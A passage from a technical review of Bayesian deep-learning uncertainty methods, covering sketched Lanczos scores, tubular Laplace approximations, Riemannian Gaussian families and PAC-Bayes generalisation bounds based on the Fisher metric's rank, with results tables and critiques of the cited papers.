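where the columns of $U$ are orthonormal and span the directions that change the training outputs, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how strongly the output at $x$ reacts to the weights in general. The term with $U$ removes the part of that reaction that the training data have already tied down. For the straight line at $x = 3$, the terms are 10 and 8, which leaves 2. This is the square of the standard deviation of 1.41 found earlier.

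In practice, $U$ contains only the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Local ensembles, a 2019 method, had already used this score, but with the Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The method's main limitation was memory, since storing $k$ eigenvectors takes $kD$ numbers. For a network with 200 million weights and $k = 30$, the eigenvectors take up 24 gigabytes.

*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) reduces the memory needed by the Lanczos method by compressing each vector as soon as it is computed. The Lanczos method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Gauss–Newton matrix and makes each result orthogonal to the previous two vectors. In exact arithmetic, this would make all the vectors orthogonal, and only three would need to be in memory at a time. In practice, rounding errors break the orthogonality, and the method finds some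 of the leading eigenvectors several times. The usual remedy is to make each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory.

The alternative is to let the errors happen and correct them at the end, on much shorter vectors:

1. Run the version of Lanczos that keeps only three vectors in memory.
2. Compress each new vector from $D$ numbers to $s$ numbers, store the short version and discard the long one.
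3. After $k$ steps, make the short vectors orthogonal to one another. They form the matrix $U_S$.
4. For a new input, compress the rows of its Jacobian in the same way and compute

$$\mathrm{SLU}(x) = \lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 - \lVert U_S^\top S J(x)^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

The compression matrix $S$, known as a sketch, randomly flips the signs of a vector's entries, applies a Fourier transform, keeps $s$ randomly chosen entries and rescales them. The sign flips and the transform spread the vector's length fairly evenly over its entries, so a random selection usually gives a good estimate of lengths and inner products.

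Miani and colleagues tested the postponed correction on a LeNet with 44,000 weights. They compared the space spanned by its ten main directions with the space from the version that uses more memory. The projections onto the two spaces differed by only 0.03 in operator norm, where 0 means identical.

### The error bound and the memory

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the compression changes the score by at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$, provided that $s$ is at least of the order of

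$$\frac{Ck}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log D\,\log\frac{Ck}{\delta}.$$

The main text describes this as accuracy up to a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, but the proof only bounds the error relative to the whole squared Jacobian norm, not to the difference left after the subtraction. At $x = 1.1$ on the straight line, the squared norm is 2.21 and the score is 0.005. An error of one per cent of the norm would be about four times the score, and the estimate could be negative. The problem is worst for inputs close to the training data.

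The experiments also used sketches too small for the bound to help, so the evidence for the method at these settings is empirical. Up to constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{Ck/s}$. For FashionMNIST, with ten outputs, $k = 132$ and $s = 1{,}000$, this gives 1.15, an error larger than the squared norm itself. For CIFAR-10, with $k = 81$ and $s = 10{,}000$, it gives 0.28.

Building the sketch requires storing at most $4D + s(k+1)$ numbers, and scoring new inputs requires $D + s(k+1)$. Total memory still grows in proportion to $D$, but $D$ is no longer multiplied by $k$. The logarithmic growth in the number of weights described in the abstract applies only to the compressed basis.

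### Results at equal memory

The main comparison gave each method a budget of about three vectors of length $D$. Ordinary linearised Laplace could then use three eigenvectors, and a deep ensemble could contain three networks. The sketched score could use between 30 and 132 directions. By the formula above, it needed closer to four vectors than three in most of these runs. The extra vector consists of random signs, which a computer can store as single bits, so this hardly affects the fairness of the comparison. These are the AUROC values, averaged over three to ten trained networks:

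| Method | MNIST against FashionMNIST | MNIST against KMNIST | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CelebA against held-out faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketched Lanczos | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SWAG | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
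| Deep ensemble | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The sketched score does clearly better than linearised Laplace on FashionMNIST against MNIST, on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on the held-out faces. Even with a larger memory budget of ten vectors, linearised Laplace reached only 0.88, 0.72 and 0.70 on these tests, below the sketched score with its smaller budget. The noise from compression evidently hurts performance less than having too few directions.

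This advantage disappears when memory is plentiful. In Miani, Roy and Hauberg's CelebA experiment, each method could store the equivalent of 300 vectors. The sketched score used 1,000 directions and had the same averages as linearised Laplace on all three groups of faces.

In the MNIST tests, the sketched score had an AUROC of 0.26 for photographs of clothing, far below chance, while an ensemble of three networks reached 0.94. Sketching cannot be the cause of this failure, because linearised Laplace failed in the same way, and a budget of ten vectors raised the sketched score's AUROC only to 0.28.

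The Jacobian's size may explain this result. The network had 15,910 weights and one layer of 20 tanh units, and the score removed only 45 directions, so much of $\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$ may have remained even for digits. Clothing fills more of the image with bright pixels, which can push tanh units into their flat range. The outputs then react less to most of the weights, and the score falls. Whatever the cause, a large variance in the null space does not reliably indicate unfamiliarity in every network.

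On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the sketched method scored 0.54, barely better than chance, whereas the projected posterior of Miani, Roy and Hauberg scored 0.836. Both use the same null-space covariance but compute it differently. The sketched method removed only 81 directions, computed from 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and summed the variances of all outputs instead of taking the largest. The networks were also trained separately. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, but the gap is far larger than the differences between most methods within either study.

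Miani and colleagues trained a Swin transformer with about 197 million weights on ImageNet, holding out ten classes. The sketched score had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight classes they report, ranging from 0.56 for pineapples to 0.83 for volcanoes. On the eighth, odometers, it scored 0.37, while SWAG scored 0.52. They left out the other two classes because no method reached 0.5 on them, which makes the results look better than they were. The figures all come from a single trained network, so small leads, such as 0.63 against 0.62 for lighters, may be due to chance.

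The compressed basis also cannot produce weight samples, because the compression is irreversible. It gives a score for ranking inputs but no averaged class probabilities, so it cannot correct an overconfident classifier.

### Using both subspaces during training

Alternating projections and the sketched score both start from a trained network. *VIKING* (Matthiesen, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the split during training. It uses variational inference, which chooses an approximate posterior by optimisation, with a family of distributions built on two linear subspaces. One subspace represents uncertainty on the training data and the other represents uncertainty elsewhere, so the posterior does not have to treat the observations as noise-free. A stochastic extension of alternating projections makes this practical for large networks. The subspaces are still flat, although the sets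 of weights that keep a network's outputs fixed are usually curved.

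## Curved posterior families and generalisation bounds (2025 and 2026)

A flat subspace matches a curved set of equivalent weights only near the trained network. A Gaussian bent by a metric can follow the set farther from that network. In principle, the bent Gaussian can take almost any shape, but the known proof builds the metric from the exact posterior, which is what researchers are trying to approximate.

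### Two ways to bend a Gaussian

*Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions*, by Nathaël Da Costa, Bálint Mucsányi and Philipp Hennig, compares two families of approximations. A reparametrised Gaussian approximation draws $\psi$ from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$ and returns $\varphi(\psi)$, where the change of coordinates $\varphi$ is a diffeomorphism, a smooth map of weight space onto itself with a smooth inverse. A Riemannian Gaussian approximation draws a velocity from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ and returns the endpoint of the geodesic with that initial velocity, as Riemannian Laplace methods do.

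The Riemannian family contains the reparametrised one, by the argument that Yu and colleagues used for posteriors that are Gaussian in other coordinates. The required metric is $K^\top K$, where $K$ is the Jacobian of $\varphi^{-1}$. This metric has zero curvature.

Conversely, the exponential map of a flat metric is a diffeomorphism if geodesics can continue forever. Some flat metrics do not meet this condition. For example, under the metric $e^{2\theta}$ on a single weight, the geodesic from 0 with velocity $-2$ reaches minus infinity after half a unit of time.

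Da Costa and colleagues also state that the exponential map is not a diffeomorphism when the metric is curved, but this does not hold for every curved metric. In the hyperbolic plane, which has constant negative curvature, geodesics from one point spread apart and never meet again, so the exponential map is a diffeomorphism. Positive curvature can bring geodesics back together, as on a sphere, where all the meridians from the North Pole meet at the South Pole.

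### Exact in principle

For any distribution with a smooth density that is positive everywhere, Da Costa and colleagues prove that some $\varphi$ makes the reparametrised approximation exact. Some flat metric therefore makes the Riemannian approximation exact too. They build $\varphi$ from the Rosenblatt transformation, a known construction that turns the weights into independent standard normal numbers:

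1. Replace $\theta_1$ with the probability that the first weight is smaller than $\theta_1$. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace $\theta_2$ with the same kind of probability, given the value of $\theta_1$. Continue through the weights, each time conditioning on all the earlier ones.
3. Convert each uniform number into a standard normal one.

Reversing these steps turns a standard Gaussian into the target distribution. For the "squiggle" distribution that Yu and colleagues used, with $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ independent, the construction recovers the coordinate change they already knew, up to scaling.

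For a network, step 1 requires integrating the posterior over the other $D - 1$ weights. This is as hard as computing the marginal likelihood, and anyone who could do it for every step could draw exact samples without a metric. Rotating the Gaussian before applying $\varphi$, or taking the weights in a different order, generally gives another exact map, and none of these maps need be related to the network's Jacobian. The theorem also does not require the starting distribution to be Gaussian.

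An exact map can also be unmanageable. For example, if the posterior over one weight is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at $-5$ and 5, the map has to stretch the middle of a single Gaussian across the gap between the peaks. Its slope at zero is $e^{12.5}$, about 270,000. A geodesic solver would have to handle a metric that changes by many orders of magnitude along the path.

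People want one method that works for many datasets, and the pullback metric provides this for datasets that share their inputs and noise level. Da Costa and colleagues show that a single $\varphi$ usually cannot turn Gaussians into every member of a family of posteriors. An invertible map preserves the KL divergence between two distributions, and therefore the Fisher distances between Gaussians. It cannot produce a family of posteriors whose Fisher distances differ from those between the Gaussians.

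They suggest choosing a $\varphi$ that is exact for one posterior, or one that minimises the average divergence over a range of posteriors, but leave open how to do this well. Their argument concerns a fixed $\varphi$, which corresponds to a fixed flat metric, so it does not show how well a network's curved metric can perform.

### A tube around a low-loss path

Rodrigo Pereira David, of Brazil's metrology institute Inmetro, proposed a shape simple enough for large networks. David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, starts from the regularised pullback metric $G(\theta_*) + \alpha I$ and splits its eigenvectors into two groups. Directions with eigenvalues near $\alpha$ hardly change the outputs, and one of them sets the initial direction of a path $\gamma$ through weight space. The $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues point across the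 path. A sample has the form

$$\theta = \gamma(t) + N(t)\,L(t)\,z, \qquad t = \frac{z_0}{\sqrt{\alpha}},$$

where $z_0$ and the $k$ entries of $z$ are independent standard normal numbers. The columns of $N$ are the transverse directions, and $L$ sets the width of the tube. The variance is about $1/\alpha$ along the path, as under the prior, and about $1/(\lambda_i + \alpha)$ across it, where $\lambda_i$ is the pullback metric's eigenvalue in that direction.

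Straight null-space steps drift off the curved set of equivalent weights, so the path has to bend. In the two-weight ReLU network with targets $2x$, for example, the loss gradient pulls drifting weights back towards the curve $w_1w_2 = 2$. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a revised version of the paper, describes the procedure for large networks as follows:

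1. Use the Lanczos method to find the $k$ directions in which the loss curves upwards most steeply at the MAP estimate.
2. Take a short step along the path, then subtract a multiple of the loss gradient's component orthogonal to the path.
3. Use the actual displacement as the next direction of travel, and adjust the transverse directions so that they stay orthogonal to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path has $T$ stored points.
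4. To draw a sample, pick one of these points at random and add Gaussian noise in the $k$ transverse directions. Validation data determine the overall amount of noise.
5. Run the resulting network itself, without linearisation, and average the predictions.

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales hidden values with averages collected during training. Those averages are wrong for sampled weights, so the method recomputes them from training images for each set of sampled weights.

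The method's main practical advantage over earlier Riemannian Laplace approximations is that sampling requires no geodesic solver. This simplification leaves out most of the geometry that motivated the method. The method uses curvature from the cross-entropy Hessian instead of the pullback metric, and computes it only at the MAP estimate. For large networks, the path starts in a random direction orthogonal to the $k$ steep ones, not along the flattest eigenvector. The revised paper accordingly calls the Fisher information a motivation for the method and drops "Riemannian" from the title.

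The tube also covers very few directions. The algorithm keeps only the steepest ones and gives all the others zero variance, so it cannot produce the "flattened tube" that David described in the first version, in which flat directions beside the path would get a large variance. The tube is also not a reparametrised Gaussian approximation in the sense of Da Costa and colleagues, although the first version claims it is. With $k = 30$ it maps 31 numbers to about 11 million weights, and such a map cannot be a diffeomorphism of weight space, so the universality theorem does not support it.

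### What the tube adds on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The main experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-100. The path had 40 points spaced 0.01 apart, so its nominal length was 0.39. An ordinary Laplace sample would move the weights much further, because the prior noise alone has a typical length of about 200 at the prior precision of about 265 that the first version used for most of the network. The tube avoids underfitting largely by leaving out this noise, as Laplace diffusion does.

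The revised paper gives averages over five separately trained networks, with 25 samples from each tube:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |
| MAP estimate | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
| Sampled Laplace, last layer | 72.4% | 1.356 | 0.262 | 0.874 |
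| Linearised Laplace, last layer | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| Low-rank linearised Laplace, all weights | 74.3% | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.843 |
| SWAG, diagonal | 74.4% | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.852 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.2% | 0.953 | 0.048 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number chosen on validation data. It uses no posterior, yet it achieves about 90 per cent of the tube's improvement in negative log-likelihood over the MAP network. The tube has a clear advantage in calibration error, which is lower than with temperature scaling for all five networks. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during prediction, has practically the same negative log-likelihood as the tube.

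The wide gap between the tube and last-layer Laplace comes mostly from differences in tuning. The tube's noise level was chosen to minimise the validation loss, while the two last-layer methods used the prior precision that maximised the estimated marginal likelihood. When David tuned the last-layer prior precision on validation data too, the best value was 10,000, which shrinks the posterior so much that the predictions are effectively those of the MAP network.

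Most of the tube's benefit does not come from its curved path. On three of the networks, a straight tube centred on the MAP estimate had a negative log-likelihood of 0.958 and a calibration error of 0.015, compared with 0.956 and 0.016 for the full path. Recomputing the steep directions along the path gave 0.955 and 0.013, but added about 89 minutes per network. By the end of the path, the recomputed directions differed by an average of 71 degrees from those carried along from the start, but the predictions hardly changed.

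David also replaced the steep directions with random ones under the same prior. For all five networks, the random directions gave a lower negative log-likelihood but a higher calibration error.

The path has a larger effect on predictions after fine-tuning. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 were adapted to a small amount of CIFAR-10 data, the networks at the two ends of the path gave different top classes for 10 per cent of images, compared with 5 per cent for networks trained from scratch. Sampling along the whole path more than doubled the variance of the predicted probabilities. However, its negative log-likelihood was 0.647, the same as for a tube placed at the far end of the path and close to the 0.649 for a tube at the start. The validation loss also rose by about 0.06 along the path, so the extra disagreement is partly due to worse networks.

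On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the tube lowered the MAP network's negative log-likelihood from 2.776 to 2.464. Temperature scaling reached 2.390 and an ensemble 2.292. The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the straight tube. The tube lowered the calibration error in all ten splits of the evaluation data but slightly worsened accuracy and negative log-likelihood. Temperature scaling did better than the tube on both calibration error and negative log-likelihood.

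Storage limits the size of network the full method can handle. Keeping 40 points with 30 transverse directions each takes about 55 gigabytes for 11 million weights in single precision, and would take about five terabytes for a billion. The straight tube needs only one set of directions, which reduces storage by a factor of 40. David names transformers with billions of weights as a major computational challenge for future work.

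### Spreading within and across sets of equal outputs

Miani's two-step exploration, also from 2026, keeps the geometry that the tube gives up. The projected posterior spreads only in the null space, and the tested version of Laplace diffusion only outside it. The new construction does both in turn and replaces the flat null space with the curved set of weights that give the same training outputs:

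1. Start at $\theta_*$ and spread within this set, by a random walk or along its geodesics. Distances within the set are Euclidean, scaled so that the variance is $1/\alpha$ in every direction, as under the prior.
2. From the point reached, move across such sets. The metric for this step is $\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}(I - P) + g(G)$, where $P$ projects onto the directions that change the training outputs, and $g$ is a function applied to the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$.

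Because $\varepsilon$ is tiny, any movement within a set is extremely long under the second metric, so the sampler barely moves that way. Giving the null-space directions enormous lengths instead of zero avoids the usual difficulty with a degenerate metric.

In the ReLU network with inputs 1 and 2, unit noise and $\alpha = 1$, the first step moves from $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ along the curve $w_1w_2 = 2$, so the slope stays at exactly 2. The second step moves at right angles to the curves of constant $w_1w_2$ and changes the slope. With $g(\lambda) = \lambda$, this change has a standard deviation of 0.447 regardless of where the first step ends.

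This posterior would therefore fit the training data but include networks that disagree on other inputs. Nobody can yet sample it efficiently in a large network, because the first step must stay on a curved surface with thousands or millions of dimensions. Miani shows informally that a diffusion under the full regularised metric approximates this posterior when $g(\lambda) = \alpha + \lambda$. The published image results for Laplace diffusion do not test this version.

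### From the metric to a PAC-Bayes bound

Miani's purpose in combining the two steps was to prove that overparameterised networks generalise. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss on new data of networks drawn from a distribution $q$, using their training loss and the distance of $q$ from a prior $p$. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) gives a standard version. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training data,

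$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\,R(\theta) \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\,\hat R(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) + \log(1/\delta) + s^2/2}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss on new data, $\hat R$ is the average training loss, and $s$ limits how much the training loss can vary between datasets. The prior must be fixed before seeing the data, so tuning $\alpha$ on the training set, as is common, invalidates the guarantee unless the bound accounts for it. Other versions, for bounded losses, divide the KL term by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ but multiply the training loss by a larger factor.

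The KL divergence is usually what makes such bounds useless for large networks. For a Gaussian $q$ centred at $\theta_*$ with precisions $g_1, \dots, g_D$ along its axes, and a prior with precision $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2 + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\ln\frac{g_i}{\alpha} + \frac{\alpha}{g_i} - 1\right).$$

An axis along which $q$ is 10 times narrower than the prior contributes about 1.8. A million such axes contribute about 1.8 million, far more than a typical number of training examples. An axis along which $q$ is as wide as the prior contributes nothing.

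The null space lets most axes stay that wide. Suppose the model is linear in its weights and has Gaussian noise, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $G$. Spreading along axis $i$ raises the total expected training loss by $\lambda_i/2g_i$. Adding this to the KL term gives each axis a cost of

$$\frac12\left(\ln\frac{g_i}{\alpha} + \frac{\alpha + \lambda_i}{g_i} - 1\right),$$

which is smallest at $g_i = \alpha + \lambda_i$, where it equals $\tfrac12\ln(1 + \lambda_i/\alpha)$. This is the precision of the Laplace approximation, which is exact here. Null-space axes have $\lambda_i = 0$ and cost nothing, so the number of terms in the sum is the rank of the metric, however large $D$ is. The total training loss plus the KL divergence then equals the negative log marginal likelihood. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* uses the same kind of link to argue that approximations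 of the marginal likelihood control a bound on the expected loss.

In a real network, a Gaussian as wide as the prior in the null space would underfit. The two-step posterior keeps the training loss low by following the curved set. Miani derives a formula with one term for each non-zero eigenvalue, averaged over the endpoints of the first step.

The printed formula needs two corrections. The logarithm should contain $g/\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/g$, and the constant $-(D - r)/2$ is missing, where $r$ is the rank. For the straight line $\theta_1x + \theta_2$ with unit noise, $\alpha = 1$ and the single observation $y = 3$ at $x = 1$, the smallest possible sum of expected loss and KL divergence is 2.97. The corrected formula gives this value, but the printed one gives 2.37, which no posterior can achieve. The missing constant is essential in large networks. When the posterior spreads as widely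 as the prior in $D - r$ directions, the expected squared norm of the weights rises by about $(D - r)/\alpha$. Without the constant to cancel this increase, the bound would grow with $D$.

Miani presents the theorem as informal and the proof as a sketch, and several steps remain open:

- The architecture has to be "smooth enough", with no definition of what that means.
- The neglected terms are of the order of $1/g_{\min}^2$, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $g$ at a non-zero eigenvalue. With $g(\lambda) = \lambda$ and an eigenvalue of 0.01, that is 10,000.
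- The proof assumes that second steps from different points never reach the same weights. Where they do, the densities add up and the true KL divergence is larger than the formula allows.
- It treats the spread over a curved set as if the set were flat, and does not work out the limit of small $\varepsilon$.

Curvature can also increase the prior's penalty. In the ReLU network, a step of length 1 along the curve from $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ raises the squared norm of the weights from 4 to about 5.9, whereas a straight step raises it to 5.

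The bound also conflicts with the geometry. Only $g(\lambda) = c\lambda$, with $c$ constant, measures steps purely by their effect on the outputs. But this choice lets the weights move very far along directions with small eigenvalues, where the prior penalises them. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, one axis contributes about 48 to the bound for $g(\lambda) = \lambda$ and 0.005 for $g(\lambda) = \alpha + \lambda$. Miani calls the mismatch "rather bizarre" and suspects that a tighter bound exists, perhaps with another prior.

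Miani and colleagues have since developed the argument formally in *Lower expected Fisher rank implies better PAC generalization* (2026), using a different PAC-Bayes bound and a slightly different two-step construction. They show that the generalisation guarantee improves as the expected rank of the Fisher information falls.

### When rank is informative

A bound proportional to $r/N$ can still be useless. If a network has more weights than training outputs and its Jacobian has independent rows, the rank is $NC$, so $r/N$ equals $C$, the number of outputs per example, however much data there is. The bound is not much more useful for a network with 40,000 non-zero eigenvalues and 60,000 training examples if each eigenvalue is 100 times $\alpha$. The terms $\tfrac12\ln(1 + \lambda_i/\alpha)$ then add about 1.5 per example to the bound, while assigning equal probability to ten classes gives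 a loss of 2.3.

If the eigenvalues are instead a hundredth of $\alpha$, the same terms add only 0.003 per example. The size of the eigenvalues relative to the prior therefore matters more than the exact rank. *Flatness After All?* (2025) supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proposes measuring generalisation by a soft rank of the loss Hessian, which counts large eigenvalues almost fully and small ones hardly at all, for example by counting each eigenvalue $\lambda$ as $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha)$. The paper shows that this measure captures expected generalisation asymptotically if the network is exactly calibrated and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Many trained classifiers are overconfident and so don't meet the calibration condition.

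*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures sharpness by the trace of $G^{-1}\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and derives a PAC-Bayes bound that gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ decreases. The bound is undefined when $G$ is degenerate, because of the same directions that carry no penalty in Miani's approach.

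Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use the degeneracy without constructing a curved posterior. A Gibbs posterior reweights the prior by an exponential function of the training loss, so it already spreads along every set of equally good weights. Their bound depends on an integral over weight space, which they evaluate with Watanabe's theory of singular models. They derive explicit bounds for finite datasets in low-rank matrix completion and in regression and classification with ReLU networks. They find these bounds substantially tighter than classical bounds based on model complexity.

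Rescaling causes a separate problem because it can change a posterior's KL divergence from the prior without changing the functions the posterior describes. In the ReLU network, take a prior with precision 1 and a Gaussian $q$ at $(1, 2)$ with variance 0.01 in each direction. Its KL divergence from the prior is 6.1. Multiplying $w_1$ by 4 and dividing $w_2$ by 4 in every sample changes no prediction but raises the divergence to 11.8. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) removes this dependence by comparing the two distributions in a representation that rescaling leaves unchanged. Applying the same map to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, so the resulting bound is at least as tight as the original.
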